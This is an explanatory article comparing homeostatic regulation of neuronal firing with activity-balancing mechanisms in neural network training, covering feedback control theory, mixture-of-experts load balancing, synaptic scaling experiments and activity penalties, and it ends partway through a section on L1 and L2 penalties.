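# Homeostatic regulation of unit activity in brains and in neural network training

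## Neurons, artificial units and feedback control

Homeostasis means keeping some property of a system near a steady value while conditions around the system change. Mammals, for example, keep their body temperature close to 37 °C in both hot and cold weather. Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, regulate their own activity. After a disturbance, slow changes in the cell, called homeostatic plasticity, push its average activity back towards the earlier level. Engineers who train artificial neural networks have built comparable mechanisms, because parts of a network can become inactive during training or take on far more than their share of the work. In both settings, a feedback loop measures activity, compares it with a desired level and acts on the difference. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback loops, has exact results about when they settle and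 at what level.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Excitatory synapses make it more likely to fire, inhibitory synapses make it less likely, and each synapse has a certain strength. When the combined input passes a threshold, the neuron emits spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel to other cells. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second.

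Miller and Cannon (2018), in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, use a simplified model in which the firing rate r follows the input:

τ dr/dt = −r + F(g_E S_E + g_I S_I − T)

Here S_E and S_I are the incoming excitatory and inhibitory signals (inhibition counts as negative), g_E and g_I are the synaptic strengths, and T is the threshold. F rises with the input. The time constant τ is about 10 milliseconds, so the rate follows its input almost immediately.

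A slow regulator could adjust the strengths g or the threshold T. The threshold represents intrinsic excitability, which is how readily the neuron fires for a given input and depends on the ion channels in its membrane. Yang and Prescott (2023), in *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, picture synaptic strength and excitability as two dials in series. Synaptic strength sets how much incoming activity changes the voltage, and excitability sets how much firing that change produces. Neurons adjust both, and they often adjust synaptic strengths through synaptic scaling, which raises or lowers them together by roughly the same factor.

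### Units, training and experts

An artificial unit is a much cruder object. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w·x + b)

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3, the inputs 4 and 1 give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, while the inputs 1 and 1 give −2, so the unit outputs 0. The weights correspond to synaptic strengths, and the bias corresponds to a threshold with its sign reversed. Because the unit does not spike, its firing rate is defined as the fraction of input examples for which its output is above 0.

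Training sets the weights and biases. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. This rule includes no target for a unit's activity. If the activity drifts to an unhelpful level, training corrects it only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

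Many large language models also contain layers of experts. In the design of Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, a layer holds many parallel sub-networks, the experts, together with a small component, now usually called the router, that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The router is typically a single linear map. It multiplies the token's internal representation x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this as the standard form in current open-weight language models. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

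y = Σ G_i(x) E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and G_i(x) is a weight that the router derives from the scores, equal to zero for every expert outside the top k.

The design is meant to save computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger one has 384 routed experts per layer and runs 6 of them on each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, about 3 per cent. An expert's load is the number of tokens it receives in a training step. The model's largest batch is 94.4 million tokens, so an equal share would be 94.4 million × 6/384, or about 1.5 million tokens for each routed expert.

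### Why learning alone can run away

Learning alone does not produce equal shares or moderate firing rates. In the brain, the cause is Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

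A neuron with one synapse is enough to show that Hebbian plasticity can be unstable. Let the input be constant at 1, so that the firing rate equals the synaptic strength w. A Hebbian rule changes w in proportion to input times rate, which here gives dw/dt = ηw, so w grows exponentially. With many synapses, as *Models of Metaplasticity* explains, Hebbian plasticity alone often drives all of them to their maximum but sometimes silences them all. Something in the brain must prevent this, though homeostatic plasticity may not be the main mechanism. It takes hours or days, and Zenke and Gerstner argue that existing models of learning need compensation within seconds or minutes.

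Runaway feedback arises differently among the experts in a mixture-of-experts network. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) described it in an early version of the design in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*. The router assigns larger weights to the experts that happen to do best on the first few examples. The larger weights give these experts more training, which improves them, so the router raises their weights again. Shazeer and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran only the top few experts on each example.

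Selecting only the top k experts for each token puts the unselected ones at a further disadvantage. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains this in terms of gradients. If expert j is not selected for a token, its weight in the sum is exactly zero, so a small change in its score would not change the layer's output or the loss. The gradient on expert j's row of the router matrix is therefore zero. The expert isn't trained to process that token, and its router row isn't trained to select it for similar ones.

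The total load on the experts cannot grow, because every token goes to exactly k of them. One expert can gain load only if others lose it, so the runaway ends with the load concentrated on a few experts. In neurons, by contrast, the Hebbian learning rule does not bound total activity, so activity can explode.

### The parts of a feedback loop

Both cases are positive feedback, in which a deviation causes changes that enlarge it. Regulators use negative feedback, in which the changes shrink the deviation. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a control textbook, describes the loop as sensing, computation and actuation. A sensor measures a quantity, the set point is the value that quantity should have, and the error is the set point minus the measured value. The actuator is whatever the regulator changes to reduce the error. The gain determines how large a correction a given error produces,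 and the delay is the time before a correction shows up in the measurement.

| Part | Heated room | Neuron | Layer of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | air temperature | average firing rate | load of each expert |
| Sensor | thermometer | a chemical trace of activity, such as calcium | a count of tokens |
| Set point | the temperature on the dial | the neuron's usual rate | an equal share |
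| Actuator | furnace | synaptic strengths, ion channels | a number added to the expert's score |
| Gain | heat per degree of error | change in strength or channels per unit of error | size of the change in that number |
| Delay | minutes | hours or more | about one training step |

Experimenters have to infer a neuron's set point and feedback gain from how the cell recovers after they disturb it, whereas an engineer can read a heating system's set point off the thermostat and knows the gain because somebody chose it.

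### Proportional, integral and derivative control

The most common way to turn an error into a correction is a sum of three terms. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in oil refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used this scheme. With e(t) for the error at time t and u(t) for the correction,

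u(t) = K e(t) + K_i ∫ e(s) ds + K_d de/dt,

where the integral runs from the start up to the present. The proportional term depends on the error now, the integral term on all the error so far, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. K, K_i and K_d are the gains.

Take a unit whose rate is r = 10 + u and whose target is 5. With no correction the rate is 10 and the error is −5. Under proportional control the correction is u = K(5 − r). If the loop comes to rest, both equations hold at once, and

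r = 10 + K(5 − r), so r = (10 + 5K)/(1 + K) = 5 + 5/(1 + K).

The rate settles at 7.5 for K = 1 and at 6 for K = 4, and no finite gain brings it to 5. Holding the rate at 5 would take a constant correction of −5, but a proportional regulator produces a correction only while there is an error, and at the target the error is zero. With K = 4, the rate settles at 6 because the error there is −1, the correction is −4, and 10 − 4 = 6.

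The steady-state error is the error that remains after the loop has settled. Åström and Murray show that proportional control of a linear system leaves the fraction 1/(1 + K P) of the original error, where K is the gain and P is how far the output finally moves per unit of correction. In the example, P is 1. A higher gain reduces the steady-state error but makes a system with delays more prone to oscillate. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, the steady-state error falls from 0.5 to 0.17 as the gain rises from 1 to 5, and the system is unstable at a gain of 8.

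Integral control removes the remaining error. At each step, the regulator adds a portion of the error to the existing correction instead of computing a new correction from the present error. If it adds half the error each time, the correction goes from 0 to −2.5, −3.75 and −4.375, while the rate falls from 10 to 7.5, 6.25 and 5.625, so the error halves at each step. In the limit, the rate is 5 and the error is zero. The correction stays at −5 because it is an accumulated sum, which does not vanish when its input does.

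In general, if the correction and the error both settle to constants, the error must be zero, because a constant nonzero error would keep changing the integral and therefore the correction. Åström and Murray point out that this also holds for nonlinear systems. The argument assumes that a steady state exists, and none exists if the actuator cannot reach the target.

Miller and Cannon write synaptic homeostasis in this form, τ_g dg_E/dt = r_goal − r, so excitatory strength keeps rising while the neuron fires below its target and falling while it fires above. Yang and Prescott likewise call the regulation of excitability integral, because it depends on the cumulative insertion of channels into the membrane minus their continual turnover. Turnover can make the accumulated correction leak away. If it leaks at a rate λ, so that du/dt = K_i(5 − r) − λu, then at steady state u = (K_i/λ)(5 − r),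 which is proportional control with gain K_i/λ. If K_i is four times λ, the unit in the example settles at 6 again. A biological regulator that accumulates error but also leaks can be expected to miss its target somewhat, unless the leak is slow compared with the correction.

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. It extrapolates the error a short way ahead, so the controller corrects less when the error is shrinking fast than when the same error is constant. The term is zero once the system has settled, so it cannot remove steady-state error. It also amplifies measurement noise, and engineers often leave it out. In a survey of boiler and turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4 per cent of the controllers had only the proportional and integral terms.

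### Feedback, constraints and one-off corrections

Activity can be kept in bounds without a regulator in this sense. Someone who knew that the unit's rate was 10 + u could set u = −5 once, and the rate would be exactly 5. But if the baseline then rose from 10 to 12, the rate would rise to 7. Integral control would bring it back to 5, and proportional control with K = 4 would let it rise only from 6 to 6.4. Operators of early industrial controllers made such one-off corrections by hand to cancel the steady-state error of a proportional regulator. This works as long as their knowledge of the system is exact and nothing changes.

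A fixed constraint limits what can happen without measuring the quantity of interest. One example is the rule that exactly k experts run on each token. Another is in the first three expert layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, where a predetermined function of the token's ID assigns the experts, without learned scores. This prevents a favoured expert from attracting more and more tokens, but an expert assigned a very common word stays busy, and nothing corrects the imbalance. Brain models often use weight normalization, which holds the total strength of a neuron's synapses constant by weakening some whenever others grow. This stops runaway Hebbian growth but does not hold the firing rate constant, because if every input doubles, the total drive to the neuron doubles too.

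A method's name does not reliably show whether it uses feedback. Eigen and colleagues call their remedy for runaway experts a constraint, but it works by on–off feedback, like a household thermostat. It keeps a running total of the weight each expert has received, and when one expert's total exceeds the average by more than a set margin, it shuts that expert off until the others catch up. The researchers lifted the constraint for the last phase of training.

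### Why activity is an unusual thing to regulate

An ideal regulator of body temperature would eliminate every departure from 37 °C. Holding a neuron's firing rate constant in the same way would make the neuron useless, as Miller and Cannon observe, because it conveys information about its input by varying that rate.

They illustrate the need for some regulation with a simulated neuron that received ten levels of input current, switching every half second. They measured how much information the neuron's firing rate carried about the input level. When the neuron was too excitable, its rate stuck near the maximum, and when it was not excitable enough, the rate stuck near zero. In both cases the rate carried almost no information about the input. The best settings lay in between, where different inputs produced different rates.

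A regulator can therefore usefully hold steady only a statistic over many inputs, such as the mean rate or the fraction of inputs on which a unit is active. The r in the worked example is best read as such an average. Even then, we can infer little about what a unit does from its average. A unit that outputs 10 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest conveys one bit per input, but it has the same mean as a unit that always outputs 5 and conveys no information.

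Neurons in effect regulate their average activity because homeostatic changes are slow. A neuron's firing rate responds to input within about 10 milliseconds, while homeostatic changes in synaptic strength take at least tens of minutes, and probably hours, to become measurable. Brief fluctuations therefore go uncorrected, and only a lasting shift leads to a correction. It is less clear how a neuron distinguishes the two. *Wherefore Art Thou, Homeo(stasis)?*, a review of homeostatic changes at synapses, leaves open whether neurons correct continually, in proportion to the deviation, or respond only when the deviation passes some limit. For the experts in a mixture-of-experts network, the averaging is explicit, because each expert is either selected or not for a given token and an equal share can only be defined over a set of tokens. DeepSeek's engineers adjust the scores to even out the loads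 and also add a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within any one sequence.

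## How neurons regulate their own firing

Neurons correct a lasting change in their average firing mainly through synaptic scaling and through intrinsic homeostasis, a slow change in their excitability.

In its exact form, synaptic scaling multiplies the strength of every excitatory synapse on a neuron by one factor:

w_i → α w_i for every synapse i,

with α above 1 after a long spell of low activity and below 1 after a long spell of high activity. If α is 1.5, synapses of strength 1, 2 and 4 become 1.5, 3 and 6. The ratios survive, which matters because learning is thought to store information in the relative strengths of synapses. Adding 0.5 to each synapse would also raise the neuron's firing, but the strongest synapse would then be three times as strong as the weakest instead of four times.

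Intrinsic homeostasis changes a neuron's excitability without changing its synapses. In Miller and Cannon's equation, it changes the threshold T or the steepness of F, the function that turns input into firing. Because it acts on the sum of the inputs, it cannot change the relative influence of individual synapses.

Experimenters measure synaptic strength and excitability separately. Nerve endings occasionally release a single packet of transmitter without a spike, and each packet produces a tiny current in the receiving neuron. The size of these miniature currents, usually 10 to 20 picoamperes (pA) at excitatory synapses in culture, shows how strongly the synapses respond. To measure excitability, experimenters inject known currents directly into the cell, bypassing the synapses, and count the spikes.

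### Learning, adaptation and the sliding threshold

Several other processes change the same synapses and channels. They differ from homeostatic plasticity in what sets them off, in direction and in speed.

| Process | What changes | Effect of high activity | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic scaling | all excitatory synapses on the neuron | weakens them | hours to days |
| Intrinsic homeostasis | ion channels | lowers excitability | hours to days |
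| Hebbian plasticity | synapses active together with the neuron | strengthens them | seconds to minutes |
| Spike adaptation | state of existing channels | slows firing briefly | fractions of a second |
| Metaplasticity | the rule for Hebbian change | makes weakening more likely | tens of minutes to days |

Hebbian plasticity and scaling are hard to tell apart at a single synapse. Both work mainly by adding or removing AMPA receptors, the proteins through which the transmitter glutamate excites a neuron. Feighan, Thakare and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity*, review the molecules involved and find a large overlap. For example, the protein stargazin helps anchor AMPA receptors at the synapse. Enzymes attach phosphate groups to it when Hebbian plasticity or scaling strengthens a synapse, and other enzymes remove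 them when either process weakens one.

A change in a neuron's ion channels can likewise oppose or reinforce the disturbance that caused it, and it counts as homeostatic only if it opposes it. In slices of visual cortex, five minutes of firing in bursts at 30 to 40 spikes per second made neurons more excitable for at least an hour. This change was in the cells' intrinsic properties, but it was positive feedback.

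Spike adaptation reduces a neuron's firing during sustained input, but it does not restore the neuron's long-run average firing rate. Many neurons fire quickly when a steady current begins and then slow down, because potassium channels that open during firing make it harder for the voltage to reach the firing threshold. The effect wears off soon after the current stops, and the cell makes no new channels in the process.

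Metaplasticity is a change in the rule by which synapses learn. The best-known model comes from Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, who proposed in 1982 that the boundary between strengthening and weakening moves with the neuron's recent activity. With x for the input at a synapse and y for the neuron's firing rate, a simple version is

dw/dt = η x y (y − θ), with θ = ȳ²/κ,

where ȳ is a moving average of y. When the neuron fires above the threshold θ, active synapses grow stronger, and when it fires below θ, they weaken. The constant κ works as a set point. Suppose κ is 5 spikes per second. A neuron that has been firing steadily at 10 has a threshold of 100/5 = 20, so its active synapses weaken. One that has been firing at 2 has a threshold of 0.8, so they strengthen. Only at 5 does the threshold equal the rate.

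The square is essential because if θ were equal to ȳ, a steadily firing neuron would be exactly at its threshold whatever its rate, and nothing would move that rate towards 5. More generally, Zenke and Gerstner state that θ must grow faster than linearly with the average. They also report that neuroscientists still dispute whether real synapses have a sliding threshold.

The model also differs from scaling when a neuron falls silent. Because y multiplies the whole right-hand side, a neuron that never fires never changes its synapses, however low its threshold falls. Scaling still changes a silent neuron's synapses, and the experiments that revealed scaling began by silencing neurons completely.

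### The founding experiments

In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues grew neurons from rat visual cortex in dishes and used drugs to change their activity for two days. The review *How voltage-gated calcium channels gate forms of homeostatic synaptic plasticity* calls the study a landmark and explains how the drugs work. Tetrodotoxin (TTX) silences the neurons by blocking the sodium channels that produce spikes. CNQX blocks AMPA receptors. Bicuculline increases firing by blocking the receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter.

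In the silenced cultures, the miniature excitatory currents grew larger but kept the same time course. In the cultures without inhibition, firing rose at first, but over 48 hours the miniature currents shrank and firing returned almost to its normal level. Each synapse seemed to change in proportion to its initial strength.

TTX cuts the feedback loop, because no amount of synaptic strengthening can bring the spikes back. The TTX experiment therefore shows the direction in which a neuron adjusts its synapses, but not whether that adjustment would restore the original firing rate. Under bicuculline the neurons can still fire, so the loop stays closed, and the rate did return to its original level. This is better evidence that something in the culture regulates firing, although it does not show that synaptic scaling alone restored the rate.

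In later experiments, the effect was about half as strong as originally reported. In *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*, Fong, Newman and colleagues (2015) silenced cultures of rat cortex with TTX for 24 hours. The average miniature current was then 18.8 pA, compared with 12.8 pA in untreated sister cultures.

The claim of a single common factor has held up less well. The usual test ranks the miniature currents from treated and untreated cells by size and plots one list against the other. Fong and colleagues did this for cultures treated with CNQX, and a straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), but a common factor also requires the line to pass through the origin. Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, reanalyzed those recordings in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*,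 dividing each treated value by the untreated value of the same rank. The ratio rose from about 1.2 for small currents to 1.5 for large ones. With those factors, a synapse four times as strong as another would end up five times as strong. Such scaling keeps synapses in the same order of strength but increases the relative differences between them, so a roughly common factor is about as much as the data support.

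The founding result on excitability came from Turrigiano's laboratory. The researchers deprived cortical neurons of activity for two days, then injected current and recorded the spikes. Deprived neurons had a lower firing threshold and fired faster for a given current. The density of sodium current, which drives the upstroke of a spike, was 33 per cent higher than in control cells, and persistent potassium current, which holds firing back, was 37 per cent lower. Calcium currents and transient potassium currents had not changed. To test whether the sodium and potassium changes were enough to make a neuron more excitable, the researchers put them into a computer model, and the current needed to make the model fire fell from 45 to 30 pA.

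### From calcium to receptors and channels

A neuron needs an internal measure of its firing to regulate it, and the most likely candidate is calcium. Each spike opens voltage-gated channels that let calcium into the cell body, and the cell then clears it, so the calcium concentration reflects how much the neuron has fired recently. Fong and colleagues found that nearly all calcium pulses in the cell bodies of cultured neurons coincided with bursts of spikes.

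In the standard account, calcium then activates CaMKIV, an enzyme that in turn activates CREB, a protein that switches genes on. When firing falls, less calcium enters, CaMKIV becomes less active, and the cell strengthens its synapses. The review *AMPA Receptor Trafficking in Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity* describes the main evidence, an experiment in which Ibata and colleagues applied TTX to the cell body of a single cultured neuron. Within four hours, calcium in the cell body had dropped, CaMKIV had become less active, and AMPA receptors had accumulated at the neuron's synapses.

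Neurons appear to need gene expression to scale their synapses either up or down. *Emerging Link between Alzheimer's Disease and Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity* cites experiments in which both the scaling-up caused by TTX and the scaling-down caused by prolonged excitation required gene transcription, through a pathway that starts at L-type calcium channels. But part of the response happens away from the nucleus. *Pervasive compartment‐specific regulation of gene expression during homeostatic synaptic scaling* compared the cell bodies of rat neurons with their branches and found that some changes in RNA and protein occurred in both and others in only one.

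In the last step, the neuron adds receptors to the synapse or removes them. Feighan and colleagues describe one way this happens. An enzyme called PKA attaches a phosphate to one site on the AMPA receptor, which keeps the receptor at the cell surface, and another enzyme, calcineurin, removes the phosphate. Calcineurin needs calcium, and a quiet neuron has less of it, so calcineurin is less active and more receptors stay at the surface. In mice with a mutation that removes this phosphorylation site, visual deprivation does not cause the usual scaling.

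The whole process takes much longer than its first steps. Calcium rises and falls within seconds of a burst. When experimenters overexcite cultured neurons with picrotoxin, another blocker of inhibition, stargazin loses phosphate groups within two hours. Receptor accumulation was measurable after four hours in Ibata's experiment, and synapses are typically 40 to 50 per cent stronger after a day of silence. These figures come from different preparations and can't be added up, but they indicate that the slow part comes after the sensor.

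Intrinsic homeostasis probably shares the early part of its signaling chain with synaptic homeostasis, but it acts by changing ion channels. Trojanowski and Turrigiano (2021) recount in *CaMKIV Signaling Is Not Essential for the Maintenance of Intrinsic or Synaptic Properties* that lowering CaMKIV activity in cultured neurons both strengthens synapses and raises excitability. *N-methyl-D-aspartate receptors mediate activity-dependent down-regulation of potassium channel genes* reports that hippocampal neurons reduce expression of potassium channel genes during 48 hours of silence. Blocking either L-type calcium channels or NMDA receptors, a second type of glutamate receptor that admits calcium, made TTX-treated neurons no more excitable than TTX alone did. This fits the idea that silence acts by cutting off calcium, although the same result would appear if excitability had already reached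 its ceiling.

The evidence for the standard account is weaker in living animals. Trojanowski and Turrigiano used a virus to remove about 70 per cent of the CaMKIV from neurons in the visual cortex of young mice. If low CaMKIV signals low activity, those neurons should have strengthened their synapses and become more excitable. Losing CaMKIV caused neither change, and the neurons still became more excitable when the researchers closed one of the animal's eyes. Either the living brain regulates these properties without CaMKIV or it compensates well for the loss. The earlier result still replicates in culture, where *Phosphorylation by CaMKIV regulates the transcriptional repressor activity and half-life of REST/NRSF* found larger miniature currents after lowering CaMKIV in cortical neurons and traced the effect to REST, a protein that switches genes off.

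*Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors* reports that blocking spikes with TTX lowered calcium signals in the cell body and reduced CREB activation. Synaptic scaling then restored both, because the neurons had added AMPA receptors that let calcium through. If the feedback loop senses calcium, it returned calcium to normal while the neurons were still unable to fire.

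### Recovery after losing the use of an eye

Cultures lack the layers and long-range connections of a real cortex, and brains don't normally encounter two days of exposure to a drug. Closing one eye is a gentler disturbance. In *Firing rate homeostasis in visual cortex of freely behaving rodents*, Hengen, Lambo and colleagues (2013) recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex for days while the animals moved about with one eyelid sutured shut. Firing fell over the first two days, then returned to its original level over the next two to three days, though the eye was still closed. Miniature excitatory currents, measured in slices of the same brain area, also changed in both directions over this period. Fast-spiking cells, which are mostly inhibitory, followed a different time course from the rest.

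These recordings averaged over many cells. In 2016 Hengen's group followed individual neurons in rats and found that each returned to its own previous firing rate. This recovery happened while the rats were awake and active, and sleep suppressed it. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* summarises the result as showing that longer waking periods brought larger increases in firing.

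This seems to contradict the 2013 paper, which describes the rebound as independent of sleep and waking. The two results are compatible if a neuron raises its excitability only during waking but then fires more in both states. In control terms, the regulator would accumulate its correction during waking and hold it during sleep, which would slow recovery without changing the final firing rate.

The same laboratory later tested the opposite disturbance by reopening the closed eye, which drove firing above normal. The neurons returned to their individual set points, this time during sleep rather than waking, and the synapses scaled down as well. Neurons in the living cortex therefore correct both firing that is too low and firing that is too high, but at different times of day, which a single regulator with one fixed gain would not do.

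Not all neurons recover their activity, however. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) removed an eye from adult mice and used calcium imaging to track individual neurons in the upper layers of visual cortex. Only some of the excitatory neurons recovered, and the inhibitory neurons did not. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to be active together before the operation, which suggests that they belonged to a connected group.

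The age of the animals may explain part of the difference, since adult neurons may have fewer ways to regulate their firing. Yang and Prescott note that in the upper layers of visual cortex, synaptic scaling continues into adulthood, but homeostatic changes in excitability occur only during the critical period, the part of early life when vision shapes the cortex most strongly. In layer 4, which receives the input from the eyes, scaling is also limited to that period.

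One stage earlier in the visual pathway, depriving neurons of input can even make them harder to excite, whereas a homeostatic change would make them easier to excite. *Visual activity enhances neuronal excitability in thalamic relay neurons* describes rats with one eye closed for ten days, starting just before the age at which the eyes normally open. Relay neurons, which carry signals from the eye to the cortex, needed 82 pA of injected current to fire if they served the closed eye, against 51 pA if they served the open eye.

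### What triggers upward scaling

These results are easiest to explain if neurons sense their own firing and adjust their synapses to keep it steady, but the early experiments could not show this. TTX stops spikes, but without spikes nerve endings also release much less transmitter. CNQX blocks transmission, but neurons that receive less excitation also fire less. Because each drug reduces both spiking and transmission, scaling might be a response to the loss of either.

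Fong and colleagues, working in Peter Wenner's laboratory, tried to separate the effects of reduced firing from those of reduced synaptic transmission. They first grew rat cortical neurons on arrays of electrodes and recorded firing throughout the 24 hours of treatment. TTX cut firing to about 1 per cent of its earlier level and CNQX cut it only to 46 per cent, yet synapses strengthened by similar amounts, 47 and 43 per cent. Across individual cultures, the fall in firing did not predict the amount of scaling (r = −0.047). These results alone would not settle the matter, because any large enough drop in firing might produce the maximum response.

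They then blocked transmission while keeping the firing rate normal. The neurons carried a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so a flash of blue light could make them fire. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer compared the culture's firing rate with its rate before the drug, added the difference to a running total, and triggered a flash if the total showed a shortfall. This integral feedback held the rate at its old level for the full day. The synapses still scaled up as much as in cultures treated with CNQX and left to fire less, even though there was no firing-rate error for the neurons to correct.

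In the third experiment, the researchers blocked spikes with TTX but partly restored transmission with cyclothiazide, which keeps AMPA receptors open for longer and increases the spontaneous release of transmitter. The cultures remained silent, and their synapses still strengthened, but less than under TTX alone. Restoring spikes while transmission was blocked had made no difference.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from single neurons. In an earlier experiment, Ibata and colleagues applied TTX to one neuron's cell body while the rest of the culture stayed active. The neuron stopped spiking but still received synaptic input, and it still accumulated receptors. Fong and colleagues concede that they don't know exactly why their results differ. They point out that Ibata's group tracked receptors by fluorescence over the first few hours and did not monitor activity in the culture,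 whereas their own group measured currents after a full day.

Other single-neuron experiments suggest that reduced synaptic transmission, rather than reduced firing, triggers synaptic scaling. Two groups made individual neurons produce extra potassium channels, which suppressed their spikes but left their input intact. Firing recovered over a few days without the synapses scaling up, so something else in those neurons restored it.

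Scaling down may have a different trigger from scaling up. When experimenters used light to make single neurons fire more, the neurons' miniature currents shrank, which suggests that the trigger is spiking or the calcium that comes with it. *Postsynaptic Depolarization Scales Quantal Amplitude in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that raising the voltage of cultured neurons for 48 hours, by adding potassium to the medium, weakened their synapses even when spikes and the main transmitter receptors were blocked. The paper proposes that two independent signals control scaling, with sustained high voltage scaling synapses down and a shortage of the growth factor BDNF scaling them up.

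The question remains open, and in February 2026 Feighan and colleagues still used the older description of scaling as a response to long-lasting changes in firing. For upward scaling in culture, the light experiment seems the most direct test so far, because it held firing constant and measured the result. But it altered transmission across the entire dish, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant receptors might be on glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons, rather than on the neurons.

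### What is left of the firing-rate thermostat

If lost transmission is the trigger, scaling may not be a cell-wide process. When experimenters reduce transmission at only some of a neuron's synapses, only those synapses strengthen. A drug in the medium reaches every synapse, so if each one compensated on its own, the result would look like a cell-wide adjustment. The review *Nano-Organization at the Synapse* describes a mechanism that could work this way, in which weakening the small NMDA-receptor currents from spontaneous release triggers protein production in the nearby dendritic branch, which strengthens synapses without a signal from the cell body.

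A regulator of synaptic transmission would often have the same effect as a regulator of firing rate. Suppose a neuron fires at rate r = wx − T, where the synaptic weight w is 1, the input x is 10 and the threshold T is 5, so that r is 5. If the input halves, the synaptic drive wx falls to 5 and firing stops. Either regulator would then double w, which returns wx to 10 and the firing rate to 5. The two regulators differ if T rises to 8 because the cell has gained potassium channels. The firing rate drops to 2 but wx stays at 10, so a transmission regulator would leave w unchanged, whereas a firing-rate regulator would raise it to 1.3. The synapses of the neurons with extra potassium channels behaved as they would under a transmission regulator.

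Regulating transmission can also push firing away from its normal rate. In the light experiment, the neurons were already firing at their usual rate when their synapses grew by more than 40 per cent. If w is still 1.43 after the drug washes out and the input and threshold return to 10 and 5, the model neuron fires at 9.3, nearly double its old rate.

These results are consistent with neurons regulating their own firing. In Fong and colleagues' cultures, firing typically began to recover within a day of the CNQX treatment. AMPA receptors were still blocked, so stronger AMPA synapses could not have helped, and another mechanism must have been involved. Inhibitory synapses are a good candidate, because a quiet neuron can raise its firing by weakening its inhibition as well as by strengthening its excitation.

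Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues repeated the light experiment on inhibitory synapses in cultures of mouse cortex. CNQX alone cut the miniature inhibitory currents to about half their normal size, but the currents stayed normal when the researchers used light to restore firing during the treatment. Cyclothiazide enlarged the currents by about half, but they shrank when TTX prevented the extra spikes. Bicuculline, which blocks GABA receptors, strengthened the inhibitory synapses, as expected if they follow spiking. If neurons sensed activity by how much GABA they received, the block should have weakened these synapses, as silence does. The inhibitory synapses also changed by roughly the same factor, unlike the excitatory synapses.

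The researchers conclude that inhibitory scaling is a better candidate than excitatory scaling for the mechanism that regulates firing. The experiments with restored firing support this well. The evidence is weaker for increases in firing, because firing under cyclothiazide and bicuculline only tended to rise and varied widely between cultures. When the researchers treated their mouse cultures with CNQX at half the 2015 dose, the excitatory synapses did not scale up. They take this as further evidence that the two kinds of synapse have different triggers. But the dose was high enough to reduce firing, and CNQX blocks AMPA receptors, so a simple version of the transmission account would also have predicted some scaling. The researchers suggest that the mouse cultures may be less able to scale up, or that upward scaling requires a more complete block that also affects NMDA receptors.

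Experiments in living animals also suggest that changes in inhibition help regulate firing. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues cite experiments in which one day of visual deprivation reduced the firing of inhibitory cells in visual cortex, before excitatory synapses had changed much. Weaker inhibition, stronger excitation and altered ion channels may therefore all have contributed to the recovery that Hengen's group recorded over several days, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributed. It is also unclear which neurons' firing determines the strength of inhibitory synapses. In one experiment, silencing a single hippocampal neuron did not weaken the inhibitory synapses onto it, which suggests that the signal may come from the activity of many neurons, perhaps through a substance such as BDNF that active cells release.

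## Penalties, normalization and adjustable thresholds

Neuroscientists still disagree about what a neuron senses when it scales its synapses. In an artificial network, the programmer chooses which statistic of a unit's activity to control, and how. A penalty is a term in the loss that grows as activity departs from a preferred level. Normalization rescales a unit's signal on every batch to a fixed mean and variance. An adjustable threshold moves up or down with the unit's recent firing rate, following a rule separate from gradient descent.

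| Method | Set point | Memory of past errors | Competes with the task gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty on outputs | zero | no | yes |
| KL penalty | a chosen average output | no | yes |
| Normalization | mean 0 and variance 1, unless training learns other values | no | no, except through the learned values |
| Threshold rule | a chosen firing rate or band | yes, in the threshold | not directly, though learned biases can offset it |

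The task gradient is the gradient of the original loss, without any added terms.

### Penalties on activity

An L1 penalty adds λΣ|h_j| to the loss, where h_j is the output of unit j and λ is a coefficient fixed before training. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)Σh_j². Both are smallest when every unit outputs zero, so neither sets a nonzero target for activity. The gradient of the L1 penalty has the same magnitude λ however weakly a unit is active, which is enough to bring many outputs to exactly zero. The gradient of the L2 penalty is λh_j, which shrinks with the output, so this penalty reduces large outputs but rarely brings them to exactly zero.

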